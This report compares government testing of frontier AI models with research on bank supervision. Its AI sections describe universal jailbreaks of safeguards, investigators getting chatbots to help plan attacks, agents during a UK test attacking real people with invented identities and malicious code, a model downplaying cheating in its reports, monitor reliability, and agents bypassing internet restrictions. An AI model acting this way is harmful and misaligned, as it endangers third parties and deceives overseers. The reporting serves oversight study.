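Federal testers in the US also rely on consent, and they have much less money. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. That institute is now CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It has a budget of $10 million and no director. It has stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders cannot compare what the testers found with what the company did next. It reports to the White House informally,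 which may not leave much of a record for Congress to examine.

An executive order of June 2026 provides for a framework for testing frontier models. Executive orders direct federal agencies, and they can bind private companies only under a power the president already has from a statute or the Constitution. President Biden's order of October 2023, for example, used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report the results of safety tests on their largest models. A later president can revoke such an order, as President Trump did with Biden's in January 2025.

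In September 2026 the White House added a voluntary accord with six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could improve a company's risk management if the company takes them seriously. But a company could break these commitments, for example by dismissing its auditor after an unwelcome report, without breaking the law.

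Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, so auditors will regularly look inside developers even when nothing has gone wrong. In California, two bills were introduced in 2025. SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers with a certificate receive some protection from lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, and that the public be able to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill would send state officials to inspect developers. States can also use their existing laws, and Virkkunen told reporters that several states were already investigating the incidents of summer 2026, according to ECO.

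### China: approval before release

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company cannot lawfully open such a chatbot to the public until it has completed the filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed a filing.

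A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks for companies to test, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of other people's rights. The company assembles at least 2,000 test questions and draws 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

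Chinese officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had questioned models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, often about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. To pass, companies removed problematic material from their training data, compiled lists of sensitive keywords, and added filters that replace unacceptable answers while the user waits. An employee of one company said it failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked other companies what to change, and took months to pass.

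This is good evidence that power over release changes what companies build, since the companies reworked both their data and their products before launch. However, most of that work went into controlling political speech, so we can infer little from it about whether the same power would produce better safeguards against biological weapons or escaped agents. The measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during an internal test.

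### The four regimes compared

The table lists officials' powers over frontier models and their developers. EU officials have barely begun to use theirs.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main body** | AI Office of the European Commission | UK AISI | CAISSI | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| **Demand documents** | Yes, to assess compliance with the AI Act | No | Not CAISSI; Illinois requires independent audits from 2028 | Yes, as part of the filing |
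| **Test a model** | Yes, with access up to weights and source code | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| **Order changes** | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No | Not CAISSI | In effect, by holding up the filing |
| **Stop a release** | In urgent cases, or by restricting or withdrawing a model | No | Not CAISSI | Yes, until the service completes its filing |
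| **Staff and money** | Over 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit | About £66 million and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | $10 million; no director | National regulator with provincial offices |

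## Have government evaluations changed what frontier developers do?

Most of the changes that outsiders can trace to a government evaluation followed tests by UK AISI, although it cannot order developers to repair anything. These changes are mainly repairs to particular safeguards. The US government has gone much further by cutting users off from models, but its own testers seem to have had little influence on that decision. The largest changes of 2026 were at OpenAI and Anthropic, which paused some of their training after incidents rather than inspections.

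### Flaws found and fixed

The best-documented case is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July 2026. OpenAI trains Sol, the strongest model in this family, to refuse help with cyberattacks. It also uses classifiers to flag dangerous exchanges and a second model to review the flagged exchanges and decide whether to block them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI attacked these safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in every one.

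A universal jailbreak is a trick that works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. Some of UK AISI's jailbreaks let the model work through long tasks, such as finding a software vulnerability and working out how to exploit it. The testers often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak, and the model appeared to keep its full hacking ability. After each round, OpenAI changed the system and the testers tried again. A criminal would probably need longer, because UK AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the second model's reasoning, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in.

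OpenAI had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best attack it found had a 10% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Four private organisations also attacked the system for more than a month, with similar inside information. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks every time it looked. OpenAI would therefore probably have launched with at least some of these flaws if UK AISI had not reported them, although the private teams might have found a few.

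It is harder to say how much safer the repairs made the model. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. If each new jailbreak took the testers longer than the last, that would show that the safeguards as a whole were improving, but OpenAI reports only that jailbreaks often took hours and doesn't give a time for each round.

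UK AISI had a similar experience with the previous model, GPT-5.5. Its testers found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them to try, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI updated its safeguards in response, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked, and nobody else outside the company confirmed that the update fixed the flaw.

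The evidence for Anthropic is thinner. In June 2026 the company launched Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer restrictions, for vetted organisations. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the system card for the two models lists multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that thousands of hours of attacks by UK AISI, the US government and others produced no universal jailbreak. If that is right, none of the listed vulnerabilities was one. The list doesn't show whether Anthropic's own staff would soon have found the same vulnerabilities without UK AISI.

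Both companies had described such work before. In September 2025 Anthropic said that it gave government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that their findings informed changes to its defences (summarised in Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). OpenAI reported that month that American testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which it fixed within one business day. According to Transformer, neither the GPT-5.6 system card nor the Mythos and Fable system card lists a vulnerability found by the US testers. The 2025 accounts suggest that these testers were contributing more then, though both accounts come from companies with an interest in appearing cooperative.

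### Releases blocked and delayed

Days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic said it had to cut off all users to comply. It also said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, and that the jailbreak was narrow, not universal (VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*).

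Anthropic is very unlikely to have done this on its own, so the government clearly changed the company's behaviour. It is much less clear that an evaluation changed what the government did. The Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, formally made the decision, but Transformer describes the order as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listened to, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, his former AI adviser and several business leaders. CAISSI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and CAISSI's head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence on what happened.

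The same chief of staff and Treasury secretary then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. After a government review, only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5, according to Ticong. If the model was as dangerous as some officials feared, restricting access reduced the risk to the public. The restriction does not show that Anthropic became better at finding dangers or judging when a model is ready.

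The administration also delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it, again with CAISI playing little or no part. Even if officials delay a release for poor reasons, the developer can use the time to fix flaws. OpenAI kept testing its safeguards during a preview period before the general release. We would need the company's original schedule to know how much of that testing the delay made possible.

Lack of skill had little to do with CAISSI's weakness in these episodes. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, and Transformer describes its technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. But in April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. CAISSI has more recently begun reporting informally to the White House. Some critics quoted by the Associated Press in ABC News'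 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) worry that under this arrangement officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps money.

### The July tests with live internet access

In late July 2026, a UK AISI evaluation became a security incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. The testers wanted to compare a new network with an older one. They gave the models access to the real internet to download tools, and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure the models' full capabilities.

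In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They have found no evidence of resulting harm.

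Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages don't reliably estimate how often each model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) says that Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

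The test design also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without breaking the rules. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

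UK AISI had already received a warning in its earlier tests of GPT-5.6, when Sol responded to an impossible task by running code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI reported the incident in the system card. UK AISI now accepts that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It has promised tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. The clearest change in risk management after this evaluation was therefore at UK AISI rather than at the developer.

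The developers responded too. UK AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, and the next day the company promised to review how it sets the scope, isolation and monitoring of outside tests. The review can't be credited to UK AISI alone, because OpenAI was also responding to a separate case that Irregular, a private testing company, had reported on 29 July. In that case, a model was supposed to attack a fictional website in a sealed environment, but a mistake had left the environment connected to the internet, and the model broke into a real site with the same name. OpenAI linked both cases to the same problem as the Hugging Face attack.

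Anthropic said that failures in security controls and model behaviour had contributed to the incident. According to Ticong, it paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring as part of a larger review of its security testing. Even without UK AISI's evaluation, Anthropic would have had at least one other reason for such a review. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during other cyber tests (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

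### Has any change lasted?

A repaired safeguard may not carry over to the next model. OpenAI has to train some of its newest classifiers, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, separately for each model. A lasting change would affect how the company makes decisions. For example, OpenAI might refuse to release any model until outside testers had tried for a fixed number of days to break its safeguards and failed. It did not apply such a rule to GPT-5.6, which the company launched even though UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks.

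Early access for government testers is the closest to a lasting change, but it has proved fragile. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, in September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first. Ticong reports that people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times it had caused concern within the institute and the wider government. UK AISI could still test the model if Anthropic allows it, but any findings would come too late to change the safeguards before launch.

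The July incident may have made Anthropic more cautious about UK AISI, or its pause on external cyber tests may have covered this one. US limits on access seem a weaker explanation, since UK AISI tested Mythos 5 under similar limits. If the incident report did contribute, other government testers might hesitate to publish something equally embarrassing.

In one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That rate is still high, and Anthropic warns that the test does not predict real behaviour. The company had not yet finished a separate review of UK AISI's transcripts from July, so there is little basis for attributing the improvement to UK AISI's findings.

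### Findings with no visible effect

UK AISI also measures what models can do, but these results have rarely led to changes that outsiders can see. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. OpenAI rated the model's cyber risk at the second-highest level in its safety framework, below "Critical". The UK result was consistent with that rating, which OpenAI's own tests also supported. An evaluation that confirms a decision can still be worth doing, because a surprising result might have changed it.

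Other findings should affect how developers monitor their models. When UK AISI gave Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores, Sol often described what it was doing as cheating in its private reasoning, then played this down in its report to the user. Monitors that read the reasoning still worked well, but those that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable. A developer that acted on this would make sure it could read the reasoning of every agent it runs internally. It could do so without telling anyone, so a lack of visible change does not prove that the finding had no effect.

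In September UK AISI tested for the kind of behaviour it saw in July, this time entirely in simulation. It reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people build on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with the cyber classifiers off, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the public version would do this.

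This result was useful because other evidence suggested the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a different simulation, in which monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. A developer that looked only at the overall count might miss that Astra, the newer model, was worse in one important respect. But OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, more than three weeks before UK AISI published its report, and there is no public record of OpenAI delaying the release or changing its safeguards because of this finding.

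### Four chatbots, tested in secret

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for the US Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning an attack, without the developers' knowledge. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data. They then randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

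All four chatbots had some safeguards, such as refusing requests or removing information, but investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. They then assembled plans from the answers, outside sources and their own experience, and had experts review the plans. A bomb squad commander confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). GAO judged the plans "largely viable", although some answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers.

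Anthropic objected that the test had too few trials to be statistically significant and could not support a comparison of the chatbots, and GAO agreed. Random assignment does little to make groups comparable when each contains only two chatbots. Anthropic also asked whether the chatbots gave investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. Such a study would give one group of people a chatbot and another only a search engine, then have experts score both sets of plans without knowing which group produced them. GAO showed that the safeguards could fail, but it did not show how much the failure would help an attacker.

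OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added. It also gave GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, the requests behind 325 of the responses, and said that this model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. GAO did not verify this. Even if it is accurate, rerunning old requests is an easy test to pass, because a real attacker would reword a refused request.

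A high refusal rate can be misleading for the same reason, since an attacker can ignore hundreds of refusals if a few answers are enough. GAO's Kevin Walsh said one company counted more than 300 of the investigators' prompts and found that a third led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer alternatives. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Walsh replies that the investigators still got the information they wanted.

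All four companies said their products had improved since the test. GAO's test probably contributed little to any improvement, because the companies didn't know about it when it took place and they regularly replace their models and safeguards anyway. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they had done so for safety or by mistake.

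The test may have more influence through Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested it, is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee and has said one of its first hearings will examine AI risks.

### Changes that followed incidents

OpenAI made much larger changes after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It delayed its largest planned run of this training until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

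In September, OpenAI also stopped the affected training run after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, and said it would pause other tool-using work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters carried the news, which the Wall Street Journal had first reported, on the same day that UK AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra.

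The case of GPT-6.1 Astra has a planned date, a finding and a changed decision, which is the evidence we would like to have for a government evaluation. According to the reports, however, the finding came from OpenAI's own tests. UK AISI had found a similar fault in the previous model, and its work might have made OpenAI look harder for this one.

Pausing training is a bigger sacrifice for a developer than repairing a filter, because it delays the next product. It also affects models the company hasn't released. An incident may be more persuasive than a test result. A company can argue that a tester used unrealistic settings, as UK AISI acknowledges about its own July runs, but it can't say this to a business whose systems its agents have broken into. Publicity and possible lawsuits add to the pressure. But this comparison is unfair to inspections, because nobody sees any incidents they prevent.

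The threat of regulation may also have contributed to the pauses. The EU gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have wanted to fix their problems before officials asked about them. But OpenAI announced its first pause before the Commission had sent any formal requests. The questions about escaped agents came only in November, so they did not cause the summer's changes, though the answers could help officials check whether the companies made the improvements they promised. Neither company has publicly attributed any change to the questions.

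### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of government evaluations requires knowing what the same companies would have done without them. No published study appears to compare evaluated developers with unevaluated ones. Such a study would be hard to interpret, because developers that volunteer for evaluation may already be more careful than the rest.

GAO's test can't compare companies that accept government testing with companies that don't, because all four chatbots came from companies that had agreed to it. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to US government testing in 2024, and Google and xAI had agreements by May 2026. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 seem to offer a better comparison, because UK AISI tested only the first before release. But Anthropic also changed the model and its own security practices between the two, so if outsiders later broke the safeguards of Mythos 5.1 more easily,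 we couldn't tell whether the missing UK test was the reason.

A better experiment could use a single model. A developer could list twenty kinds of dangerous request and let government testers attack the safeguards against ten of them, chosen at random. After the developer had made repairs, a second team would attack the safeguards against all twenty. If the second team needed an average of 40 hours to break the safeguards the government had tested and 10 hours to break the others, the government testing probably caused the difference. Some repairs would strengthen all the safeguards, which would make the testing look less useful than it was. The experiment also would not show whether government testing changes a company's decision to release a model.

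## Does closer supervision make banks take fewer risks?

Closer supervision probably makes banks take fewer risks. The best evidence comes from an American regional supervisor that lost most of its staff in 1983. The lenders it oversaw then moved heavily into risky property investments, although the rules had not changed. Studies of larger and healthier banks mostly point the same way, but it is harder to tell whether supervision was the cause. These studies disagree about whether closer supervision reduces lending.

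### Why simple comparisons mislead

Supervisors spend more hours on banks that worry them, so heavily supervised banks would have more bad loans than lightly supervised ones even if every hour did some good. Comparing the two groups could therefore make supervision look harmful. Following a single bank over time can also mislead. If supervisors arrive when losses are unusually high, the losses may fall afterwards simply because a bad year has ended.

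Rules also tend to change at the same time as supervision. After a crisis, a government may raise capital requirements and hire more examiners in the same year, and if banks then become safer, either change could be the reason. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) adds that banks have some choice of supervisor, so risky banks may gather under a lenient one. This would make that supervisor look even less effective than it is.

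Researchers therefore look for banks whose supervision changed for a reason unrelated to their condition, while the rules stayed the same.

### Two field agents for almost 500 savings banks

Kandrac and Schlusche found such a case among savings and loan associations (savings banks), which took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers. In 1980 they held about a quarter of the assets of American deposit-taking institutions. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them, and the one for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texas had campaigned since the 1950s to move it to Dallas, but Arkansas's members of Congress were powerful enough to prevent it. By 1983 their influence had weakened, and the system's governing board approved the move. The board said it chose Dallas for its better transport connections, a reason unrelated to the health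 of the savings banks.

The move went badly, according to a revised version of the paper (Kandrac and Schlusche 2018). The regional bank's president had warned that supervisors would be hard to replace. But the staff got only a few months' notice and small relocation packages, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Of the eleven who stayed, nearly all were clerical staff or junior assistants, and only two were field agents. Those two divided the five states between them and became responsible for almost 500 savings banks. Later in the savings bank crisis, a supervisor normally handled no more than three.

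Most of those who left were supervisors, whose job was to use discretion. They worked for the regional bank, judged the quality of loans and managers, and pressed boards of directors to correct problems. The examiners, with whom they did not get along, worked for the board in Washington. Examiners checked financial statements for technical compliance but could not question the value of a loan.

The move also disrupted the examiners' work. Examinations per institution fell by 28% the following year, while the national average held steady. Many of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day. Hiring was slow, partly because the Reagan administration had ordered staff cuts. In fiscal year 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, compared with 22% nationally.

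The timing was bad because laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had just allowed savings banks to put much more money into commercial property, land and construction, which most of their managers knew little about. Kandrac and Schlusche measured risk by the share of assets in these investments. They studied only federally chartered savings banks, about 170 of which were in the district, because these faced the same capital requirements and investment limits nationwide.

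Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the risky share rose from 10% to 16% in the district and from 7% to 8% elsewhere. The estimated effect of losing the supervisors would be 5 percentage points (6 minus 1). The method assumes that both groups of banks would have followed the same trend if the supervisors had stayed. The two groups did follow the same trend in the year before the move.

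Between December 1983 and June 1985, the loss of supervision raised risky investments by an average of 3.3 to 5.0 percentage points of assets, depending on how many characteristics of the banks and their surroundings the calculation adjusts for. The effect grew to more than 7 points by the end of 1985. This was a large increase relative to both the lenders' earlier holdings of such investments, which were about 10% of assets at the end of 1982, and their capital. By the mid-1980s, the average savings bank's tangible capital, which excludes items such as goodwill, was below 1% of assets. If a savings bank with tangible capital of 1% added 7 points of risky investments, losing one-seventh of their value would eliminate that capital.

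### Oil, Texas and other suspects

Savings banks in the district might have taken more risks anyway, because it included Texas and Louisiana, where oil money had fed a property boom. Kandrac and Schlusche tested this and other explanations by changing the comparison.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | Additional risky investment |
|---|---|---|
| The district's savings banks and those in all other districts | The main estimate | 3.3 to 5.0 points of assets |
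| Savings banks in Arkansas and in neighbouring Missouri | Oil, which mattered little in either state | 4.7 to 9.1 points |
| Savings banks in Texas and in the rest of the district | Unusually reckless Texan lenders | No clear difference |
| Commercial banks in the district and similar ones elsewhere | The local economy | No clear difference |

They also compared the district with its eastern neighbour, run from Atlanta, where savings banks had started with similar amounts of risky lending. The effect was only slightly smaller, and it was also similar when they paired each of the district's savings banks with its closest match elsewhere. Savings banks with little capital did not increase their risky investments more than the others, which makes it less likely that hidden losses had pushed the district's savings banks to gamble.

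Kandrac and Schlusche used commercial banks as a placebo test, matching each savings bank with the two most similar commercial banks in the same district. The commercial banks worked in the same local economies and could make the same kinds of property loans, but they had different supervisors, who had not moved. If a local boom had caused the additional risk, the commercial banks should have taken more risk too. Kandrac and Schlusche found no statistically significant effect at these banks.

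The paper describes the commercial banks' estimate as a thousand times smaller than the savings banks'. This looks like a mistake, because the margins of error suggest that the paper gives one estimate as a fraction of assets and the other as a percentage. If so, the commercial banks' estimate is 0.3 to 0.4 points, or about a tenth of the main effect, which still supports the paper's conclusion.

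The remaining weakness in all these comparisons is that the margins of error are calculated as if each county were separate evidence, even though every county in the district lost its supervisors in the same event. If something else happened in late 1983 that affected only savings banks, and only in those five states, its effects would look like effects of the move. Kandrac and Schlusche have ruled out the most likely alternatives, but they have only one such event to study.

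### Growth, concealed weakness and failure

The district's savings banks also grew 15% to 21% faster than those elsewhere. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, by 0.2 to 0.4 points, but only because the rules let them count accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses as capital. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1 percentage point of assets. The capital requirement was still in force, but it did little to restrain the banks with almost nobody checking.

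At the beginning of 1986, the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign. The number of examinations more than tripled from 1985, and many savings banks had their first full examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76% from the previous calendar year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. The build-up of additional risk stopped when the borrowed staff arrived, even though they had no prior knowledge of the institutions. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the earlier rise in risk, because oil prices collapsed in the same months and might have ended the property boom anyway.

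By then much of the damage was done. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the additional risk raised the probability of failure by about 5 percentage points, compared with a failure rate of 26% in other districts. This implies about 24 additional failures and $5.4 billion in losses to the government's insurance fund, or more than $10 billion in 2018 dollars. The estimate is rough because it rests on the assumption that the relationship between risky assets and failure was the same in this district as in the rest of the country.

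Savings bank failures in the district also cost more than those elsewhere, by 30 to 48 percentage points of the failed institution's assets. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), the published version of the study, attributes this to officials taking longer to close insolvent savings banks and to the insurance fund ending up with more of their bad assets. Failures of commercial banks in the same district were not unusually expensive. But many of the savings bank failures were in the late 1980s, well after supervisors had returned, so it is less certain how much of the additional cost the move caused.

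### A large bank in a small district

Losing almost every supervisor is an extreme event. Governments more often have to decide whether to give more attention to a bank they already supervise. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) studies a situation closer to that decision.

Hirtle and her co-authors used the Federal Reserve's division of the country into twelve districts, whose borders date from 1913. Each district supervises its own bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). In December 2014 the largest in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A company with $20 billion would therefore be one of the most important in St Louis but a minor one in New York. The researchers expected supervisors to give the largest companies in each district extra attention simply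 because of their local rank. Time records for 2006 to 2014 confirmed this, showing that supervisors spent at least twice as many hours on the five largest companies in a district, and any others close in size to the fifth, as on comparable companies.

For each top company, they then found two in other districts that were similar in size, complexity, market share and type of business but ranked lower locally. From 1991 to 2014, the top companies had 25% fewer loans in or near default and 40% less volatile earnings than their matches, and the gaps widened when the industry was in trouble. Capital ratios were about the same in both groups, so the difference in risk would not have shown up in the figure regulators watch most closely. The top companies grew no more slowly and earned no less. The result for earnings volatility is statistically stronger than the one for bad loans, which only just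 passes a lenient test.

The 2019 revision of the paper estimates that 20% more supervisory hours go with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. That would protect a bank about as well as another 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. But the benefit per hour depends on how many additional hours the top companies received, a figure that has changed a great deal. Liberty Street Economics reported in 2016 that the top five received only 15% to 50% more hours than similar companies.

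It is also a little surprising that banks could reduce their risk without giving up any profit, yet didn't do so until supervisors pushed them. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors strengthen a bank's risk managers against colleagues who want quick profits, or pass on good practice from other banks. But the lower risk may have a cause other than supervision. A region's leading bank may attract safer borrowers, or have a valuable position that it doesn't want to risk losing. Hirtle and colleagues matched companies on market share and tried other adjustments, but acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out.

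Closer supervision may have reduced shareholders' returns. In a blog post, Hirtle and her co-authors reported that stock returns at banks that received closer attention were less risky but correspondingly lower. The published version, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), still concludes that closer attention did not reduce growth or profitability. The study provides little evidence about the largest American banks, because no company with assets above about $100 billion had a suitable match.

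### More frequent and stricter examinations

The required frequency of examinations for American banks changes when a bank passes a certain size. Rezende and Wu (2014) compared banks just below this threshold with banks just above it, which should be much alike except for the schedule. They found that banks examined more often had fewer loan losses, and Hirtle and her co-authors note that these banks were also more profitable. The comparison provides little evidence about banks far from the threshold. It would also be misleading if careful banks deliberately stayed below the threshold, or if other rules changed at the same size.

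Agarwal and colleagues (2014) used the rotation between state and federal examiners to study the strictness of supervision rather than its frequency. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's summary of the study, banks took corrective action when the stricter examiners came and tended to put it off until then. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from banks doing in the strict year what they would otherwise have spread over both years.

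The same study found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient an agency was, which seems to conflict with what happened in Dallas. Both findings could be right, since two field agents can't supervise 500 institutions strictly, but hiring more people won't necessarily make an agency with a lenient culture strict.

*Supervising Failing Banks*, by Correia, Luck and Verner, uses the same rotation to study the beginning of the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis. According to Columbia SIPA, banks under stricter supervision recognised losses sooner and paid out less in dividends. Officials were also more likely to close them, and did so faster, which saved the deposit insurer money. Counting only failures would therefore have made stricter supervision look worse.

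Studies of on-site bank inspections in Italy (Angelini and colleagues, 2021) and Portugal (Bonfim and colleagues, 2023) also found less risk-taking and less lending to weak firms after inspections, according to *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026). Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied the opening and closing of American supervisors' field offices and found that banks farther from their supervisor borrowed more relative to their capital and were more likely to fail.

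### What examiners add to the accounts

Beyhaghi and colleagues tested how much bank examiners add to what a bank's accounts already show, using confidential ratings from 25,245 examinations of 2,593 American bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each rating from the company's previous rating, its accounts and, where available, its share price. These predictions explained 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings. The researchers treated the rest as the examiner's contribution, which combines private information with personal judgment.

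This contribution was larger when examiners had better access. Relative to the average gap between actual and predicted ratings, the gap was about 15% smaller for examiners based more than 50 miles from the bank than for those within 25 miles, and 12% smaller when examiners worked off-site. It was also about 20% smaller at companies listed on a stock exchange, where outsiders already know more. We would expect this pattern if examiners learn things in person that are not in the accounts. But a bigger gap does not necessarily mean better information, since examiners may also form mistaken impressions on site. Among banks whose examiner had changed, the effect of distance remained but the effect of working off-site faded.

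Examiners' judgment also affects ratings. On the five-grade scale, an examiner who rated other banks one grade more harshly than predicted tended to rate the next bank about a quarter of a grade more harshly. Average strictness also changed over time. Ratings were on average 0.28 grades more lenient than predicted during the financial crisis, 0.08 grades stricter in 2014, and more lenient again in the years before the bank failures of 2023.

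Banks responded mainly to unexpectedly bad ratings. In the year after a rating one grade worse than predicted, a banking company's assets were 5.9% smaller, and loans fell by 2.1 percentage points as a share of its assets, from an average of 34.5%. Its ratio of equity to assets rose by 0.3 points, but it need not have raised any money, because a bank with the average ratio of 9.7% would reach 10.3% if it shrank by 5.9% and kept its equity unchanged. Ratings one grade better than predicted had little immediate effect, but bad loans later rose by 0.1 points as a share of assets, from an average of 1.3%.

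Beyhaghi and colleagues interpret these changes as effects of the ratings, and I think that claim goes further than their evidence.

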